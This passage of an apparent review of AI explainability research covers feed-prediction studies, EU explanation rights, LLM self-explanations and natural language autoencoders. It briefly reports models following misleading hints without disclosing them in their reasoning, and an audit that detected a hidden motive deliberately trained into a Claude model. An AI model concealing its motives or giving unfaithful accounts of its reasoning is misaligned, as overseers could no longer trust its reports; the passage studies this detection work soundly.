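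In an earlier version of the experiment, people predicted a feed ranked by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed that algorithm as not compact. Many participants were using other rules that happened to give the same answers, and their accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts for which the rules gave different answers. The researchers dropped this algorithm and two others from the new version, partly because all three were hard to classify. Anyone applying the theory to a real system would face the same difficulty, because there is no clear point at which a combination of concepts stops being compact.

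### Right answers from wrong ideas

Participants also described how they thought their feed worked. Those whose description matched the algorithm completely got 97.5% of their predictions right, and those whose description was completely wrong got 55%. Participants therefore had difficulty finding the right idea but could easily apply it once they had. Only 133 people gave a description that matched well or completely, and 125 of them had seen one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions.

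8% of all participants got at least 80% of their predictions right using a description that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. One person scored 87% by putting the shorter post first in a feed ranked by a formula combining likes, retweets and views. Two people were almost always right about a feed ranked by first-person pronouns because they put posts of a certain age lower. In the feed ranked by likes, anyone who compared views instead would have got every answer right, since posts with many likes also had many views.

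These people were in the same position as the broker who thought the bank rewarded long service. Someone who believes that a feed ranks posts by views may try to get more views for their post, but those views won't move it up the feed unless some of the viewers also like it. Popowski and colleagues didn't ask people how to move a post up, though they recommend that future studies do so.

People's wrong ideas were mostly about things they already associated with social media. When the algorithm did not use likes, views or similar figures, 44% of participants still thought it did. More than 50 people described adding new factors to their theory after practice questions proved it wrong. They rarely said how the factors combined, so their theories could fit almost any ranking and were of little use for predicting the next one.

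### Whether people need to know the parts

These results challenge the argument for structured internal models. Even if all four of its premises were true of GPT-4o, people would not have needed a structured model to predict how it ranked posts by writing quality, because they knew its task and could do it themselves. An attribution graph would probably have made predicting the rankings harder.

This shortcut works only when a system does something that people already have a concept for. Popowski and colleagues expect many of the algorithms that platforms use to be hard to predict because they combine too many aims. An explanation should help most with such systems, but the experiment didn't test this, because no participant received one. A single sentence would presumably have been enough to explain the comma feed. The split-quality feed would need a small structured model with two parts,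 one that checks the number of likes and one that sets whether good or bad writing comes first. A useful follow-up would give that description to only some participants.

A familiar concept is also a poor guide to rare failures. People who think a system does what they would do will expect it to be right whenever they are, and can't tell where it will go wrong. GPT-4o's instructions for scoring writing quality were to mark posts down for being too long or lacking factual content. Someone who thinks of good writing as elegant writing would be surprised to see an elegant rant score near the bottom, but most of the time they wouldn't notice that their idea of good writing differed from the instructions.

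Popowski and colleagues accept that people often need to understand a system's internals to detect its errors. They suggest that someone who browses for entertainment may only need to know that a feed ranks popular posts higher and inappropriate ones lower. But a person who posts about past self-harm, hoping to meet others in recovery, may need to know exactly what the algorithm treats as inappropriate. The self-driving car that stopped for a nonexistent vehicle is a more extreme case, because knowing what the car was supposed to do didn't help.

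The three conditions can also be used to check the parts of a structured model. The invented loan network has a part called "doubt about the applicant's reliability". The name is available and compact, because everyone has some idea of reliability. But an applicant might expect a landlord's glowing reference to reduce the doubt, even though the network uses only missed payments and years in the job. "Missed payments not yet offset by time in the job" is a clumsier name, but people would be more likely to apply it in a way that matches the network's calculation.

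### Rules or weights

Two common ways to explain a system are a list of weights, which shows how much each input counts, and a set of rules, usually drawn as a decision tree. Earlier comparisons had disagreed about which is easier to use. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared them by explaining two small neural networks to 340 people, who made 27,600 judgements in total. Each network used six inputs; one graded wines from chemical measurements, and the other decided whether mushrooms were edible from physical features. Participants predicted the networks' answers and changed an input to get a different answer.

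Weights helped more with the wines, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, where the effects weren't linear. People found rules harder to use from memory than with the decision tree in front of them, and their predictions became significantly less accurate. Accuracy didn't drop significantly with weights. With either explanation, people found it harder to change the system's answer than to predict it, because they had to reason backwards from the result.

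The third premise, that a person can learn a description and step through it in the mind, requires remembering the description as well as reading it. A decision tree is easy to follow on a page because the reader answers one question at a time. To use it later without the page, the reader has to remember every threshold and the order of the questions. A designer who tests an explanation only while people can see it could therefore choose the wrong form for people who will have to use it from memory.

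The loan network suggests that one explanation may need both weights and rules. Spare money is a weighted sum, and a tree would need a great many branches to imitate it. Job history counts only for applicants who have missed a payment, a condition that fits in a one-line rule but can't be expressed as a list of weights. A structured model can describe each part in whichever form suits it. In the experiment, each set of weights or tree was a surrogate for a whole network, so the results don't show how well people would manage with a combination.

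### Simulating the user

Rawshan and colleagues also built a cognitive model, a computer program that imitates how people reason. It stores weights, rules and examples in a simulated memory, then selects a method of answering by balancing the chance of a correct answer against the time needed. It matched participants' answers better than standard machine-learning models did and reproduced most of the main findings, including the difficulty of remembering rules. Unlike a language model that stands in for a user, a cognitive model has built-in limits on memory and effort, so it is better suited to testing whether an explanation is too demanding for people.

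The same researchers built a similar program to imitate people who use feature attributions. To find out what it should imitate, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026, *CoAX*) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI system's answers, such as whether it would call a wine high or low quality. Each student first predicted without an explanation, then with one if their session included explanations, and then saw the system's answer.

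Some explanations showed only how important each input was, and students used these in three ways. Some looked at the most important inputs and tried to recall earlier wines with similar values. Others worked out from experience which answer each input favoured, then added up the importance scores on each side. The third way was to ignore the inputs' values. One student decided that the wine was type 1 if "Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol" and type 2 otherwise. This is a mistake because an input's importance depends partly on its value. A few students found the scores confusing and stopped using them.

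Other explanations also showed which answer each input favoured, and every student used them by adding up the bars on each side. This was easy but required very little understanding of the system, since a person can add up the bars without knowing why any input matters. A better test is whether people can still predict the system's answers after the bars are removed.

Without the bars, the program predicts by recalling earlier cases, as some of the students did. Each remembered case has a strength:

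strength = exp(−α × distance − λ × ln(time))

Here distance is how much the remembered case differs from the new one, and time is how long ago the person saw the remembered case. The constants α and λ set how quickly strength falls with distance and time, respectively. The program ignores cases that have faded below a threshold. It adds up the strengths of the remaining cases for each answer, and the chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total.

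Suppose a person remembers two wines, with α = 1 and λ = 0.5. The system called the first one high quality. It is at a distance of 0.5 from the new wine, and the person saw it four minutes ago, so its strength is about 0.30. The system called the second one low quality. It is at a distance of 1, and the person saw it one minute ago, so its strength is about 0.37. The chance that the person answers "high" is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.37), or about 45%. The person leans slightly towards "low" because they saw the low-quality wine more recently, even though the new wine is more like the high-quality one.

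Rawshan and colleagues found that programs of this kind matched people's answers better than ordinary machine-learning models. This suggests that some people who appear to have learned how a system works may only be comparing new cases with recent ones. They would do well on familiar cases but have little basis for judging a case unlike any they had seen.

### How much to say, and when

Designers also have to decide how much detail to give. Kulesza's small study of music recommendations suggested that people learn more from fuller explanations, but long explanations are tiring. A popular compromise is progressive disclosure, which shows a short explanation first and more on request. Interface designers have used it since the Xerox Star, an early office computer. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposed using it for AI systems, partly because people usually explain things to each other only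 when the situation calls for it. For example, a medical system could show a patient's predicted risk with one sentence of explanation, then show similar patients and their outcomes if the doctor asked for more.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either a summary or a detailed account of an AI system's training data, shown all at once or in steps. People who read the detailed account reported more trust and better understanding, and participants preferred the detail even though it took more mental effort. Revealing the information in steps didn't effectively reduce that effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

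In a follow-up paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn against treating this as a clear success for detailed explanations. Participants' effort was only moderate, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but they read some parts of the detailed account and skipped others. Their sense of understanding may have been another case of the illusion of explanatory depth. To measure actual understanding, the researchers asked people to criticise the system and checked whether the criticisms were accurate. They consider this a limited measure, because people could draw different but reasonable conclusions from the same information.

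Layering information also requires someone to decide what is basic. In *Better Together?* (2024), people with no background in AI explored an explanation with three levels of detail. They liked being able to choose what to read, but the amount of information seemed to overwhelm them, and several answered the researchers' questions by intuition instead of looking for the answer. Some said the information most important to them was on the third level, which the designers had reserved for harder material.

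### Experts and everyone else

How many ideas an explanation contains depends on the reader's expertise. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a group of symptoms that a doctor recognises as one disorder but a patient sees as a list. A researcher who has spent months with attribution graphs may treat the feature "say a capital" as a single familiar part, while most people would first have to learn what a feature is. Cutting the number of parts therefore helps lay users only if they already have a concept for each part that remains.

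Even simple charts can confuse people without technical training. *EUCA* (2021), a study of what such people want from explanations, showed participants a chart of how outcomes were distributed in a system's training data. Some misread it even after the researchers explained it, for instance by taking it for a graph of how one input affected the prediction. The system gave one participant a 10% risk of diabetes. They wanted to see how they compared with other people because they had a family history of the disease and had expected a higher figure.

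That participant wanted an explanation because the answer was surprising. *EUCA* found that users may not need one when a prediction matches their expectations, though some want it for reassurance. Researchers need explanations even when predictions are unsurprising. The newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers was usually right, so a user would rarely have had reason to question it. Lay users depend on someone else to look for such faults, and they need an explanation that helps them tell whether the system has got their own case wrong.

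### What European law requires

In the European Union, people can have a legal right to an explanation they can understand. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told the customer that it had given certain personal details "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, but this didn't explain why the company had refused her.

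The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had instead thought that the information should include the mathematical formula, the value the company had given the customer for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

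The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must match the calculation, so a plausible story that doesn't match it would fail. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible enough for people to use, which a list of the network's weights would not be. The Court said the purpose of both requirements is to let people challenge the decision. It also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

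The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A structured model could supply this information, but so could a few separate what-if statements, though these might leave out useful information. In the loan network example, the bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that an income of 5,500 a month, instead of 4,000, would have led to an approval. The applicant would not learn that 4,500 would be enough once the missed payment was off the record. Someone who knew the network's two parts could work that out. The Court did not say how to check whether people understand an explanation, so a company might satisfy a judge without testing its explanation on a customer.

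Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a second right, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, provided the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because it applies to decisions an organisation bases on a system's output, an explanation may have to cover how staff used the output as well as how the system produced it.

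BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise violations of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight. Even a perfect model of the system's inner workings wouldn't show whether humans oversee it, because that depends on the organisation using the system.

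Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment kept the general starting date but gave some provisions their own dates, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Most of the duties in Chapter III now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the later date as applying to the high-risk systems themselves. Companies may therefore argue that they don't have to give these explanations until December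 2027, though the GDPR right doesn't depend on either date.

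## Explanations that a system gives in plain language

A chatbot can explain its answers in plain language. Users can ask why it gave an answer, have it reword anything unclear, and ask further questions. But the explanation is more text from the same language model and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

A language model's account of itself can come from three places. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They can also justify an answer after giving it. And researchers have built tools that read the numbers inside a model and describe them in sentences.

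### What ties the words to the processing

A language model produces each new token from the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer can change that answer. Researchers test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or putting a mistake in it. In earlier experiments described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, researchers added a misleading hint to the prompt, and models followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning.

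A justification that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. It could still be correct if the model could access the processing that produced the answer, but even people often can't do this with their own thinking. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers then secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

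The most direct way to check a justification is to make the change it implies and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent do this for thousands of unexpected answers. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program. One function multiplied a random fraction by its first input, called "max", rounded down and added its second input, called "min". Inputs of 10 and 2 therefore gave numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma got it wrong in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused the mistake.

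Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can use its internal state to predict its own behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One version of each learned from data about itself, and another learned from data about the other model. A model that could use its internal state should have predicted itself better than the other model trained on the same data, but the other model did just as well. Earlier studies of this question had conflicting results, and larger models might differ.

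Tools that read a model's inner activity are connected to its processing by design, but their descriptions can still be false, and researchers check them in other ways.

### Whether self-explanations help people predict

An explanation that doesn't reflect the model's processing might still help people predict its answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and 50 yes/no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each question had seven changed versions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed version. They then predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation, which was either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

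Participants predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, where guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy was roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700. No group answered twice without explanations, so some of that gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time. With such a small sample, the study therefore can't show that the explanations helped at all. The rise in confidence was much larger and fits the illusion of explanatory depth.

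Participants' notes suggest that they tended to do well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, from which a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and the models' accuracy rose far more than the participants' did, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. However, the models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of the gain may be a greater willingness to guess. They were also poor stand-ins for people, agreeing with the participants' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time. Reasoning written before the answer helped the models no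 more than justifications written after it. If the benefit came from a causal link between the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning should have helped more.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations also comes from models predicting other models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model it tested improved predictions of that model's behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations evidently contain information about what a model will do, but the result doesn't show that a person could extract it.

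Training a model to explain itself better can backfire. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the explanations that their agent wrote after its experiments. The models' own explanations of new cases helped weak predictors of their behavior but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Believing these claims could do more harm to strong predictors, whose own predictions were already fairly good.

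### Turning inner activity into sentences

The most ambitious of the new tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and one token, and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for reducing:

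loss = average of ‖h − h′‖²

h is the original activation, h′ is the reconstruction, and the bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Researchers report a score of 1 − loss ÷ V, where V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the tools for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the verbalizer to summarise the text the model has just processed, then penalising it for departing too far from that style.

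Suppose a verbalizer always described unit B in the loan network as the applicant's distance from the nearest branch. For the refused applicant, whose unit B is 1, it would write "distance 1", and the reconstructor would learn to turn that back into a 1. The pair would get a perfect score while giving every applicant a false reason. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a good score shows that a sentence identifies an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

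An intervention is a better test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, its habits to a house and its carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme. So the description had identified something that affects the rhyme, although the method is far from reliable.

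The descriptions also contain plain errors. According to one, the same poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are more often right about a text's theme than about its details, and that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading for themes and confirming findings by other methods. A lay reader who sees a fluent paragraph about a model's "thoughts" is unlikely to know which sentences to discount.

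More training doesn't reliably fix the errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final phase of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

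### Parts without links

Tools that describe a model's activations in plain language can find things the model doesn't report. Anthropic had an AI auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge things like the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the request, the model did better when it was given descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the essay itself.

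Predicting what a change to the prompt will do is harder. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether an edit would substantially change that model's behaviour. Opus could also consult one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of them improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Two other predictor models gave the same result.

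The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. They supplied the parts of a structured model without the causal links, much like the concept display in Motional's test car. A hidden motive is easier to find in these descriptions because the prompt doesn't mention it, so any reference to it stands out.

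Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked, and tested whether the tool's description could show if the mark had caused the model to answer incorrectly. Neither their improvements to the tool nor longer training helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, these tools can't provide the reasons that intuitive understanding requires, however well written their descriptions are.

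### Names for the parts of a graph

Attribution graphs show the links between features, but someone has to name and group the features, which can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave this job to GPT-5 mini, which described each feature from texts that activate it, sorted the descriptions into named groups, and then merged or dropped groups that added little. This cost 3 to 61 cents per graph.

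To score the groups, Patel and colleagues had a language model write a description of each one. Given that description, another language model had to pick the group's feature out of ten feature descriptions and say which five of ten texts activate the group's features. They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs.

| Groups made by | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
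| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random sorting | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini had an advantage on the first task because it had sorted the features by the same kind of description as the test uses. On the second task, which uses the texts themselves, its groups were about as good as the human ones. The scores show that the names fit the features, but because no person took either test, they don't show that the finished graph helps anyone predict the model.

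Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic groups included the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and boosting it made the right answer more likely. But on arithmetic, the names were too coarse to describe what the features did.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules to name features by how they respond to several related prompts. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is", but in other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so its role was to promote that word. To check the names, the researchers suppressed the groups of features for one state and boosted those for Texas, hoping to change the model's answer to Austin. This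 worked for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 when people had labelled the Texas groups and none with random features. The researchers kept the best of several combinations and strengths for each pair of states, which raises the totals but doesn't explain the gap between these results and those with random features. Results varied on other topics, with the method redirecting 77.8% of answers about who wrote a book but only 18.9% of those about painters' first names.

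Automatic naming could make it practical to produce graphs for many more prompts. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because a language model's wrong names are as readable as its right ones.

### Explanation by conversation

A chatbot can also explain a system other than itself. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to existing explanation tools. When a user asks a question, the language model chooses a tool, fills in the details from the conversation, runs the tool and puts the result into words. The tools can report a prediction, explain it, or work out what would happen if an input changed.

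Nguyen and colleagues added this layer to TalkToModel, an older system that handles questions through fixed grammar rules and often fails to identify what words like "it" refer to. Thirty lay participants used both versions, which had the same underlying explanation tools, to answer nine multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes. They answered 92.1% of the questions correctly with the new version and 59.0% with the old one. The new version also took about half as many turns per correct answer (1.32 compared with 2.70). Participants rated it as clearer and better at following the conversation, and 80% preferred it.

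The effect is large, and because the tools were identical, it is fairly clear that the conversation caused it. But the researchers had chosen questions that the system could answer, and participants could consult it while answering. They could look answers up, like someone with a complete table of the loan network's outputs. Testing understanding would mean closing the chat and asking participants to predict the model's answers for new patients.

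In separate tests, with questions about sentiment analysis and heart-rate prediction, the new layer's replies matched the tools' output in over 91% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure whether that output accurately described the underlying model. If a tool returns a misleading attribution, the language model will turn it into a fluent but misleading sentence.

Even so, follow-up questions can correct some of the faults of a fixed explanation. The refused loan applicant mistakenly added up attributions that held only for one change at a time. In a conversation, the applicant could ask what would happen if the job history were longer and the missed payment were also off the record. A system that reran the network would correctly answer that the bank would still refuse. The applicant wouldn't need to know what an attribution was, but would need to think to ask about both changes together.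 Someone who had learned the network's two parts would see why that question matters.

A chatbot that answers from its own text, without running anything, is just as easy to use but lacks that check. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but barely more accurate. The study didn't vary how well the explanations were written, so it can't show that fluency caused this. An experiment could test this by giving people the same content in clumsy and in polished prose.

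Users can rerun a chatbot, but they can't rerun a bank's decision. If the chatbot attributes an answer to a detail in the question, they can remove that detail and ask again in a new conversation. One repeat isn't enough, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. Gemma avoided its mistake about the random numbers in four of 30 attempts even with the misleading names in place, so a user who renamed the inputs and tried once could have credited the new names for a success that was due to chance.
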